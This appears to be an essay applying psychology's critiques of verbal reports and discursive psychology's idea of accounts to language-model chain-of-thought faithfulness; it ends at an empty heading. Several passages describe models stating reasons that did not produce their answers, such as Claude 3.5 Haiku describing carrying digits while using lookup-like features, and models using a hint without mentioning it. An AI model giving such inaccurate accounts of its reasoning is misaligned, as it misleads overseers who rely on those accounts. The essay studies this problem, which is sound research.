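# Reading a language model's stated reasons: discursive psychology's critique of verbal protocols applied to chain-of-thought

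## Background: chain-of-thought, verbal protocols and discursive psychology

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Many such models write out steps of reasoning, called *chain-of-thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm, and tells the model to think step by step. The model writes "I need to find the perimeter", notes that the third side is missing, and brings in the Pythagorean theorem. It adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13. It then gives its answer, 30 cm.

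Anyone who knows school geometry can check each of those steps and confirm that the answer is right. But a reader can't tell from the steps whether the model used them to reach 30. The triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 is a common textbook example, so a model that had seen it many times in training might produce the 13 without squaring anything and still write the same lines.

Many researchers nonetheless treat the steps as showing how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and had GPT-4o sort them by how heavily each relied on the text to explain what the model was doing. By that rough count, 217 papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, based their central claims on reading the text this way.

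Psychologists have argued for about a century over the same problem in people. Some collect people's accounts of their thinking as evidence of how they think. Discursive psychologists instead study what people accomplish by talking about their thinking, and do not treat the talk as a description of what happens in the mind.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such runs.

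On each run, the model turns the tokens into lists of numbers and sends them up through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the lists and passes the result to the next. These lists are the model's *activations*, or internal activity, and the numerical operations that lead to each next word are its *computation*. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which activations travel only upward through the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next run.

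This process produces chain-of-thought in the same way as any other text. The blog post *what is reasoning* illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model. The only mechanical differences between the model's reasoning and its final answer are that special marker tokens separate them and ordinary software sends them to different places.

Some models write chain-of-thought because the user asks for it, and Korbak and colleagues note that this text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. Reasoning models, such as those of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, are trained further to write at length before answering. In the basic form of that training, the reward depends on the final answer alone, so it shapes the chain-of-thought only through what the steps contribute to a good answer.

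### Chain-of-thought and the texts around it

The *visible answer* is the text addressed to the user after the chain-of-thought. It may be just a number, or it may include its own worked solution. The model writes the reasons in that solution for a reader, after finishing its preliminary reasoning.

Companies often withhold the chain-of-thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes "internal reasoning tokens" that the model uses before it responds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells programmers that the thinking text they receive is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models return no thinking text by default. According to *extended thinking*, an earlier page of Anthropic's documentation, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning does not see it. Anyone who studies hesitations or changes of mind in the wording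 of such a summary is therefore studying a second model's paraphrase.

An *after-the-fact explanation* is what a model writes when someone asks, after it has answered, how it reached the answer. Barez and colleagues retell a well-known case from Anthropic, where researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced which parts of its internal activity contributed to the answer. They found features that carry out addition alongside others that behave like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup features. Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of chain-of-thought, but the model gave its explanation after answering and in reply to a question, so it is weak evidence about text that a model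 writes before answering.

### Causes, justifications and faithfulness

There is nothing wrong with the schoolbook method as a reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95. Six and nine make fifteen, write five and carry one; three and five and one make nine. It is a *justification*: it supports the answer, and would support it equally well if a parrot had given the answer. A *causal explanation* has a different job, which is to identify what produced the answer, and here the method of carrying fails, at least if the tracing is right. (The tracing has a weakness of its own. Researchers draw these maps of internal activity from a substitute model trained to imitate the original, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress, and the maps are only as good as the imitation.)

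A causal explanation of an answer can also fail to justify it. When a model copies its answer from a note in the question, the copying explains why it gave that answer but may not justify it.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasons match what actually produced the answer, so it is a causal notion. Researchers contrast it with plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation satisfying. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formally stating the contrast in 2020. The explanation about carrying the one is highly plausible because most readers would do the sum that way themselves.

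Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements. First, each step must be causally relevant. A step fails this requirement if someone could replace it with its negation and the model would still give the same answer. Second, the conclusion must depend causally on the steps. Suppose the triangle question contained a false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model might copy 32 into its last line and answer 32 without mentioning the hint, and the geometry above that line would then have little effect on the answer. Third, the reasoning must be complete. It must disclose every critical cause, though it need not describe every internal operation. Fourth, it should be sound, meaning correct by the ordinary standards of good reasoning.

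Soundness doesn't fit well with the other requirements. A model can reason badly and record its reasoning accurately, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and that record would be faithful in the ordinary sense. They still require soundness because they also want explanations that people can use.

Reading a model's reasoning steps does not establish that they are faithful, even if they are coherent. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with three expressions: a problem *e*₁, an intermediate step *e*₂ and a solution *e*₃. The chain is consistent if *e*₂ follows from *e*₁ and *e*₃ follows from *e*₂. But a model could write the same three expressions after computing *e*₃ directly from *e*₁, without using *e*₂. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to replace *e*₂ with an expression that does not follow from *e*₁ and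 check whether the solution matches the altered step or the original problem. *RFEval* (2026) applies the same idea to whole passages. It defines reasoning as faithful if the output keeps a consistent stance throughout and if inserting contrary reasoning changes the stance of the model's subsequent reasoning or of its answer.

### Verbal protocols

A *verbal protocol* is a record of what a person says about their thinking during or after a task. *What Is Going Through Your Mind?* (Güss, 2018) traces the practice to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who asked participants in his laboratory to look inward and describe their thoughts in detail. The problem with this method, known as introspection, was that no one else could observe a participant's thoughts to check the description. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren et al., 1994) traces the solution to a small body of research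 in the 1930s and 1940s. Karl Duncker, who studied problem solving, and Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess players, had people talk while they worked and used the recorded words, which anyone can inspect, as data. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon then used such records to build detailed computer models of problem solving, in work published in 1972.

Cognitive scientists now use the think-aloud method less than they once did, largely because transcribing and coding the talk takes so long, but they have not abandoned it. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to say everything that went through their minds as they tried to make 24 out of four given numbers. Software prompted anyone who fell quiet, and language models did most of the coding.

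### Discursive psychology

Discursive psychology took shape in Britain in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It grew out of Jonathan Potter and Margaret Wetherell's 1987 book *Discourse and Social Psychology*, and Potter and Derek Edwards, colleagues at Loughborough University, developed it under its present name in their 1992 book *Discursive Psychology*. One of the observations that prompted it was that the same person will evaluate the same thing differently in different settings (Wiggins and Potter, 2007). This is a problem for psychologists who treat evaluations as expressions of a fixed inner attitude. Potter and Wetherell took the variation as a clue to what the speaker was doing with each evaluation on that occasion.

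A later introduction by Edwards and Potter, again titled *Discursive Psychology*, generalises the point by treating talk and writing as "a domain of action in its own right". People use words, including descriptions of their own thoughts and feelings, to blame, justify, invite and reassure. For example, a speaker who says they reached an unwelcome opinion reluctantly makes it harder for a listener to attribute the opinion to prejudice. Edwards and Potter take no position on whether the reluctance is genuine. Their claim differs from the cynical one that people misreport their thoughts to look good, because the cynical claim still compares the talk with a state of mind behind it.

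### Talk during the task and talk afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) call verbalisation *concurrent* when people voice information while attending to it, and *retrospective* when they answer questions about earlier thinking. Chain-of-thought precedes the answer, so it roughly corresponds to concurrent verbalisation, or thinking aloud, while an explanation given after the answer roughly corresponds to a retrospective report.

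A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier shows how a retrospective report can miss a cause. Maier asked people to tie together two ropes that hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to weight one rope and swing it. People found it much sooner when the experimenter brushed against a rope as if by accident, setting it swaying, and later handed them a pair of scissors as the only tool they needed. Yet those who felt that the solution had come to them all at once said afterwards that they had not noticed the swaying rope or had not used it. Van Someren and colleagues attribute such errors partly to memory, which loses some of a person's thoughts and can add others that the person never had. This explanation does not fully apply to the model and its sum, because the question and the answer are still part of the model's input when it explains itself.

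The philosopher David Chalmers also compares chain-of-thought with thinking aloud. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the two "at least analogous", because in both the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning once they are put into words. Their form can differ greatly, however. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) quotes people saying "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "let's see" while multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads. Their talk is fragmentary because the instructions tell them to concentrate on the task and explain nothing to anyone. The triangle solution, with its numbered steps and full sentences, looks much more like an explanation for a listener. Other chains-of-thought are less polished, and *what is reasoning* describes those of GPT models as sounding "really funny".

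### Report, account and working step

One line of the triangle solution gives the hypotenuse as 13 cm. A reader can treat this line as a *report*, a description of something that happened in the model, and ask whether it is accurate. Researchers treat chain-of-thought this way when they call it faithful or unfaithful.

A reader can also treat the same line as an *account*, something that makes the answer understandable or acceptable to someone. The reader then asks what the line does and for whom. It may show a student where the 30 comes from, or head off the suspicion that the answer was a guess. Discursive psychologists developed this way of reading for human talk and writing, and applying it to a model's chain-of-thought is an inference from their work.

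The line may also be a *working step*, a part of the computation, like a digit noted in the margin of a long multiplication. If it is, changing the 13 to a 14 should change the later text. Even if it does, the line may still be a poor description of how the model arrived at the number.

These readings can all be true at once. The 13 might feed into the final sum and also reassure the user, and the theorem written above it might have played no part in producing the 13.

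## Stated reasons as reports: when psychologists trust what people say about their thinking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people who explain their own judgments and choices are mostly guessing. Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended the use of verbal reports as data, with a theory of how people produce them. They developed the theory further in a book, *Protocol Analysis*, which they revised in 1993. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, though later writers often set them against each other.

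### What people can put into words

In Ericsson and Simon's account, long-term memory holds a great deal but takes time to search. Short-term memory holds only what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items, and new items soon push out old ones. People can directly report what is in short-term memory. They must first retrieve anything else from long-term memory, if it was stored there, and they sometimes retrieve the wrong thing.

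When someone multiplies 17 by 45 in their head, their short-term memory might hold, at different moments, the 45, the 7, the 3 to carry, the first partial product of 315, and finally 765. They could mention any of these, but they couldn't explain how they knew that seven fives make thirty-five, because that answer comes straight out of long-term memory with no step in between to notice. Practice has a similar effect on whole tasks, as the steps get faster and stop passing through short-term memory. Experts therefore often can't describe steps that beginners can.

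Ericsson and Simon then sort what people say into three levels, based on what has to happen between having a thought and voicing it. At Level 1 the thought is already in words or numbers, and the person simply says it. At Level 2 the thought is something like an image, and the person has to find words for it. At Level 3 the person has to think further. They may have to pick out thoughts of one kind, as drivers did when researchers asked them to call out every hazard they noticed. Or they may have to come up with something they would not otherwise have considered, such as the reason for a move in a puzzle.

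Saying "315" aloud puts nothing new into short-term memory, so it should not change the calculation. Putting a picture into words takes time, and people may leave some of it unsaid when the task gets hard, but their thoughts should still follow the same course. But to answer a request for reasons (Level 3), people have to bring in new information, which can change what they do next, so Ericsson and Simon's 1993 edition does not count Level 3 as thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon defended their method in 1998 against Peter Smagorinsky, who held that putting thoughts into speech develops them.

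Older experiments mostly support the predictions. Karpf (1973) had 40 people think aloud and 20 work in silence while they figured out which feature, such as size or colour, marked the correct letter in a series of pairs. The two groups solved about as many problems, but the people who talked took about 50 per cent longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves shifting disks from peg to peg. These people needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and they did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found that people who stated their reasons silently to themselves improved just as much, so the benefit came from coming up with reasons rather than speaking them. Asking for reasons therefore changes how people solve the puzzle, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how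 they solve it when nobody asks.

### Asking without leading

Researchers who accept this theory are careful about how they ask. Reinhart, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Think-aloud interviews*, describe the routine they used with statistics students. The student reads a question aloud and thinks aloud until reaching an answer. The interviewer speaks only to remind the student to keep talking, and waits until the end of the session to ask why the student took a particular approach.

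This can turn up thoughts that nobody would have guessed. One question involved 25 ducks and a scale that breaks after the fifth weighing. A student took the broken scale as evidence that the fifth duck was the heaviest. Reinhart and colleagues had meant to test students' grasp of probability, so they rewrote the question so that the ducks fly away instead.

When people report on their thinking afterwards, Ericsson and Simon recommend asking them immediately, about one particular occasion, and with questions that are as open as possible. A person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything. But if they say, without being prompted, that they first tried to get X and then did something with it, their account is hard to explain unless they remember doing so.

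Pressing people for an answer can make their reports less accurate. In an experiment by Rommetveit and Kvale, a boy playing a wheel of fortune had learned to tell from the patterns it displayed whether he was about to win. He said he did not know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description.

### Guessing at causes

Nisbett and Wilson asked people why, a kind of question that Ericsson and Simon later advised against. They changed one thing in a situation, measured whether it made a difference, and then asked people whether it had.

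In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise word pairs, some of them chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When asked whether the pairs might have influenced them, about a third of the students agreed, but their agreement did not match the real effect. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for another the students who reported one outnumbered those probably influenced by more than two to one.

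Some of the students' reasons may still have been true. If one student in ten gives the target answer without help, and two in ten give it after learning the word pair, then about half of the second group would have given it anyway. For them, having a mother who used Tide may be the right explanation. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the cue was often only one cause among several, and that people may have been right that something else mattered more.

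The stocking study is harder to dismiss. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson admit that a few may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, but that would not explain why nobody mentioned it unprompted.

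People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. They removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut did not detectably change how strongly the extract affected readers, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

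Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by drawing on ideas about what usually causes what. People who grow up in the same culture share many of these ideas, for instance that worry keeps people awake or that good fabric makes people like stockings. Someone explaining a choice looks for a cause that fits these ideas, and the search feels like looking inward. If this is right, outsiders who know the situation only from a description should give much the same answers and make the same mistakes.

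Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling post. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not read the file predicted the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

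| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose predictions correlated .98 with the actual effects. Both groups could draw on the common belief that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson would therefore count a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is sensible, but the correlations behind it are less reliable than they look because each compares only five pairs of averages.

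### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

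People noticed the swap at once in only about 13 per cent of cases, and in no more than about a quarter when those who later said they had suspected something are counted. The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features, such as earrings, that the woman they had picked did not have. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*. They compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no difference in how specific, emotional or certain they were.

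### The case for trusting reports

Ericsson and Simon accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but object that many of the people in these experiments could not have answered from memory. To know whether the spilled coffee had lowered her rating, a reader would have had to compare that rating with the one she would have given without the coffee. She had never made that comparison, so she had no memory of it to report.

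Other questions came close to asking for speculation. In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that the experimenters said would cause palpitations and trembling. They could blame the pill for their symptoms, and they tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. The experimenter then told them they had taken more shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" A typical answer was that the person had built radios in the past and had perhaps got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon doubt that anyone would take this question as a request to search their memory.

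The two sides draw different lessons from Maier's rope experiment. Nisbett and Wilson stress that fewer than a third of the people who solved the problem after the hint mentioned it, even after persistent questioning. They add that Maier gave some people a useless hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord, and that all of them credited the useless one. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint, a result that writers on the experiment usually leave out.

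What people say during a task generally fits what they do. Verplanck and Oskamp had claimed otherwise, because people in their experiment who stated the right rule for sorting picture cards often put the cards in the wrong pile. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963 and found that the pictures were ambiguous, so that even people who knew the rule made the same share of mistakes. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

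Talking may also change the thinking. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked as they worked with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy, with an average correlation of −.03, but people who were told to describe or explain their thinking performed better than people who worked in silence. Talking of any kind tended to slow people down. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this pattern three decades earlier, though this means Ericsson was involved in both the prediction and the test.

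An average near zero can also hide real effects in particular groups or tasks. In *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Russo and colleagues as further evidence that talking can change how people work on a task.

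### Thinking aloud on a large scale

Automatic transcription now lets researchers look for such changes in much larger groups. In the number game that Wurgaft and colleagues used, people who thought aloud solved 49 per cent of the problems. A control group of 60 people who were not asked to talk solved 53 per cent of the same problems, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those who thought aloud also took longer, 125 seconds on average against 118.

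Wurgaft and colleagues found no sign that talking changed which problems people found hard, as it might have if it had changed their methods. Problem difficulty correlated .79 between the talking group and the control group, about as closely as between random halves of the talking group (.83). The test is indirect, because people can find the same problems hard while using different methods.

The larger change is that analysis has become faster and cheaper. Human coders needed over eight hours on average to turn 50 recordings into maps of which sums each person had tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly 5,000 in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other.

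The recordings also have gaps. Wurgaft and colleagues had to drop 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task, despite the reminders to talk. In the rest, only 9 per cent of trials contained a stated subgoal, such as looking for two numbers that multiply to 24. People may have set subgoals more often without saying so. Duncker warned in 1945 that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", and Ericsson and Simon repeat the warning.

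In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) asked whether what people say while deciding adds any information beyond their choices. They used recordings of 72 people thinking aloud as they chose between risky options. A language model wrote small programs to imitate how each person chose, using either the choices alone or the choices and the words together. The researchers then tested the programs on ten further choices by the same person.

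With the words included, the programs fitted the new choices better on average, but for only about 60 per cent of the people. The best program was also of a different type for 69.4 per cent. Often it combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each option before comparing the options, whereas the earlier program had compared the options' values directly.

This partly meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because the words and earlier choices together predicted choices better than the earlier choices alone. The change of type is weaker evidence, because Xie and colleagues do not say how often the type would change between two runs on the choices alone, and because a program that predicts someone's choices may still work quite differently from the person.

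### Information and process

Much of the dispute disappears once we separate the information a person was attending to from the process that used it. The person multiplying 17 by 45 can report the 315, but not how memory supplied the 35. Nisbett and Wilson make the same distinction, accepting that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees just as the solution appeared. Nisbett and Wilson are willing to believe that the professor had this image and even that it helped. They deny only that the image was the process that solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon reply that Nisbett and Wilson's list of what people know is almost exactly what their own theory places in short-term memory.

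An explanation with "because" usually goes beyond such information. A student who says "I thought of my mother's laundry" may be remembering a thought, but one who says "I said Tide because my mother uses it" is making a claim about what produced the answer, which the student has to infer much as an onlooker would.

Choice blindness fits this division less neatly. Johansson's participants had seen the face they preferred only moments before, yet most did not notice that it had been replaced. They were wrong about the choice itself as well as its causes. Ericsson and Simon can reply that short-term memory loses its contents within seconds, and that asking for reasons with the wrong photograph in view is a leading question. But if people can lose track of a choice that quickly, even reports given straight after a task are less reliable than Ericsson and Simon's advice implies.

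Both camps judge what people say by whether it is true. Ericsson and Simon compare a person's words with their problem-solving moves, while Nisbett and Wilson compare a stated reason with a measured effect. Hint tests of language models closely follow Nisbett and Wilson's design. Researchers add a clue to a question and check whether a model that uses the clue says so. Discursive psychologists object that scoring talk for accuracy leaves out what the speaker was using it to do. For example, the student who told a psychologist that his mother used Tide was also responding to a request to explain himself.

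## Stated reasons as accounts: what explanations do in conversation

The student who named Tide mentioned his mother, which made his choice look sensible to the person asking. Sociologists use the term *account* for a statement that makes conduct understandable or acceptable.

The idea owes much to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who argued in 1940 that sociologists should study motives as words people use when someone questions what they have done, rather than as hidden causes of action. Every social setting has its own stock of acceptable motives, which Mills called a *vocabulary of motive*. For example, a shopkeeper can explain a decision by saying that it made more money, but the same reason would be unacceptable from a surgeon explaining an operation.

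Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman gave the term "account" a narrower meaning in 1968. In their sense, people give accounts when someone might find fault with them. With an *excuse*, speakers admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it, perhaps because the bus was late. With a *justification*, they accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad, as a soldier might after killing an enemy. (This kind of justification defends a person's conduct, whereas the schoolbook method of addition justified an answer.)

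People seldom have to account for conduct that looks ordinary. In *Bill and Monica*, Locke and Edwards (2003) analyse President Clinton's testimony to a grand jury in August 1998 about Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. The questioners suspected that he had tried to influence her evidence in another case. One of them pointed out that he had given her more gifts on a single day in December than ever before. After four seconds of silence, Clinton said they were a going-away present and a Christmas present as well. He did not dispute that so many gifts needed explaining, and he explained them by combining two ordinary occasions on which giving a gift needs no special motive.

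Harold Garfinkel used "accountable" more broadly. He founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of their social world and keep it orderly. He thought people constantly act in ways that let others see and say what they are doing. Someone who stands a pace behind the last person at a bus stop is recognisably queuing and need not explain. Jayyusi (2025), in *Accounts*, adds that ethnomethodologists treat accounts as part of the action, and that people may have to account for an account. For example, a guest who gives a strange excuse for leaving early may then have to explain the excuse.

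### Recipient design and stake

Harvey Sacks began conversation analysis, which Potter and te Molder describe in *Talking cognition* as the study of natural talk as a medium for action. Sacks and his colleagues used the term *recipient design* for how speakers fit their words to their particular listeners. Wiggins and Potter give the example "let's go to my Dad's house for lunch", where the speaker could have called the same man "Steve". Saying "my Dad" makes sense if the listener is a friend who has never met him. To a sister, the speaker would probably say "Dad".

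Listeners also consider what a speaker stands to gain or lose by being believed, which discursive psychologists call the speaker's *stake*. Wiggins and Potter give the example of people who phone a child protection helpline. Callers have to present the abuse as serious, but if they make it sound too serious, they may seem remiss for not having called the police. They should sound upset by it, since a caller who seemed to enjoy reporting it would be suspect. They also have to avoid sounding as if their real aim is to make trouble for noisy neighbours.

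Speakers often deal with a suspicion before anyone has voiced it. Edwards and Potter quote an interviewee who says that there have to be restrictions on immigration, then immediately adds "unfortunately" and says he would love a world in which people could go where they like. He presents his opinion as forced on him by the facts. This doesn't show that he is wrong about immigration or about his wishes, since people with a lot at stake can still be right.

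### Three principles

One of discursive psychology's three principles about talk and writing is that talk is oriented to action, even when it looks like plain description. In one of Edwards and Potter's extracts, a counsellor describes a typical quarrel. Jack says he goes to the pub because Jill nags, and Jill says she only nags because he goes to the pub. Each gives a cause and also blames the other, without using a word such as "fault" or "blame". Edwards and Potter therefore reject the idea that particular words correspond to particular acts. The counsellor calls the quarrel "the Jack and Jill situation", which blames neither of them.

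Talk is also situated. What people say depends on what someone has just said. After a question, for example, others expect an answer and may wonder about a silence. Talk can depend on the institution too, although doctors in a surgery don't always talk about medicine. It also depends on what objections others might raise. Michael Billig, who studies rhetoric, found that people usually offer opinions where disagreement is at least possible. Wiggins and Potter give gravity as an example of something few people argue about over dinner.

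Finally, talk is constructed and constructive. Speakers construct it from words, idioms and categories, and they use it to construct a version of events or of someone's mind. People who say they "boiled over" present their anger as a physical event that briefly got out of control. If they said they had been angry with a colleague for months, they would be describing a grudge, and would be more accountable for it.

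### John Dean's testimony

In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, testified to a Senate committee about the White House's cover-up of its part in the Watergate burglary. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings, and some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in the Oval Office. Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with the transcripts that Nixon later published.

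Neisser distinguished three ways in which Dean might have been accurate. *Verbatim* recall reproduces the exact words, while memory for *gist* preserves the sense of a particular conversation. Neisser coined the term *repisodic* for the third, a memory that seems to be of one event but draws on what many similar events had in common.

The first meeting was on 15 September 1972, just after a grand jury had indicted seven men, none of them senior. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, praised his work and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean also claimed to have warned that the cover-up might unravel. The transcript of the opening contains none of this. Later in the meeting Dean said nearly the opposite of that warning, that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser scores Dean's recall of the gist of the opening close to zero. Yet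 Nixon clearly knew about the cover-up, because Dean and Bob Haldeman, the chief of staff, discussed it in front of him.

Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 much better. He had prepared a report for the President, in which he warned of "a cancer" close to the presidency, and delivered it over about an hour. His testimony gives the gist of that hour accurately and comes close to his wording about the cancer, except that he claimed to have said it would kill the President himself. He barely mentioned the rest of the meeting, after Haldeman joined them. In both parts of the meeting, Nixon had said he could find a million dollars for the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered the remark but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier.

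Neisser concludes that Dean was often wrong about individual conversations but right about what they had in common, which was that Nixon wanted the cover-up to succeed and was willing to break the law for it. Neisser attributes many of the errors to Dean's vanity. Dean remembered the September meeting as he thought it should have gone. The comparison is narrow because Neisser had apparently complete transcripts for only these two meetings. Transcripts also omit things. Nixon may have waved Dean to a chair without speaking, and Neisser cannot tell whether "You had quite a day today" was a compliment.

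### Remembering as a way of answering

Edwards and Potter (1992), in *The Chancellor's memory*, object that all three of Neisser's categories compare testimony with a supposedly true original event. They propose to examine what Dean was doing with his testimony at a hearing where senators were deciding whom to blame and he might become the scapegoat. Brown and Reavey (2015), in *Dilemmas of memory*, quote Edwards and Potter's central claim that "Dean's truth is indistinguishable from his mode of accounting".

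The approach works well on Dean's remarks about his own memory. When Senator Inouye doubted that anyone could recall so much without notes, Dean replied that he had used newspaper clippings to jog his memory, and that he had been a quick student who didn't have to work very hard. But when he had to say whether he could repeat the President's words, he said, "my mind is not a tape recorder, but it certainly receives the message". The first answer defends the amount of detail in his evidence, and the second allows for errors in it, because if a quotation turns out to be wrong, Dean can still say that he got the message right.

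Senator Baker wanted exact words. He asked whether Nixon had actually said that nobody in the White House had been indicted. Dean replied that "there was a reference" to it, and when Baker pressed him, he said he could not recall. Baker kept asking, and Dean eventually said that Nixon had told him he appreciated how difficult the job had been. Dean agreed that this was "close to the exact language", although it was not. But by then he had avoided several requests for a quotation, and a witness who can't quote the President at all starts to look unreliable.

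Neisser noticed this too. He writes that Dean "ducks" some of Baker's questions, and suggests that Dean finally gave in because his whole testimony might otherwise have been discredited. Neisser and his critics therefore partly agree about what happened in the exchange. But Neisser uses the pressure of the hearing to explain why Dean's answers departed from his memory and from the tapes, while Edwards and Potter study the exchange itself and hold that no single version can be taken as Dean's real memory.

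Neisser's detailed findings still hold despite their objection. Nixon did not open the September meeting by praising Dean, whatever one thinks of "true original events". Neisser's broader conclusion, that Dean was fundamentally right, is more open to question. Neisser admits that he knew the outcome in advance, because the officials whom Dean accused had gone to prison. His conclusion therefore rests partly on trials in which lawyers could dispute the same testimony.

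Locke and Edwards found that Clinton used lapses of memory in a similar way. A questioner asked whether he had spoken to Lewinsky by phone before she visited the White House on a particular day. Clinton said he did not recall, but "may well have". Because he had not denied the call, evidence of it could not prove him wrong, and saying he did not remember it gave him a reason not to describe what they discussed. He also came across as careful to claim only what he knew. Locke and Edwards do not try to settle whether he had really forgotten.

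### A briefing without a tape

Edwards and Potter's second case had no transcript. In November 1988 Nigel Lawson, Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), gave a private briefing to journalists from the Sunday newspapers. They reported that he planned to means-test benefits for pensioners, and he denied having said so. A recording might have settled the matter, but nobody could produce one, and its absence became part of the dispute.

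Each side had to explain how the other could be so wrong. Both accepted that the journalists' reports agreed. The journalists' defenders could cite this as evidence of accuracy, since so many people were unlikely to have misheard the same thing. Lawson cited it as evidence that the journalists had concocted the stories together afterwards.

Edwards and Potter observe that both sides kept their stories coherent by explaining away the other's version as error. They compare this with Neisser, who blamed Dean's mistakes on vanity and still concluded that he had told the truth. The comparison is fair up to a point, because Neisser did decide which of Dean's statements mattered and which were only slips. But he had a transcript that showed where Dean had gone wrong, whereas Lawson and the journalists disagreed even about where the errors were. Edwards and Potter study how people argue about the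 truth when they have no agreed way to check it, so their work is little help in finding out what Lawson said.

### "Rock solid"

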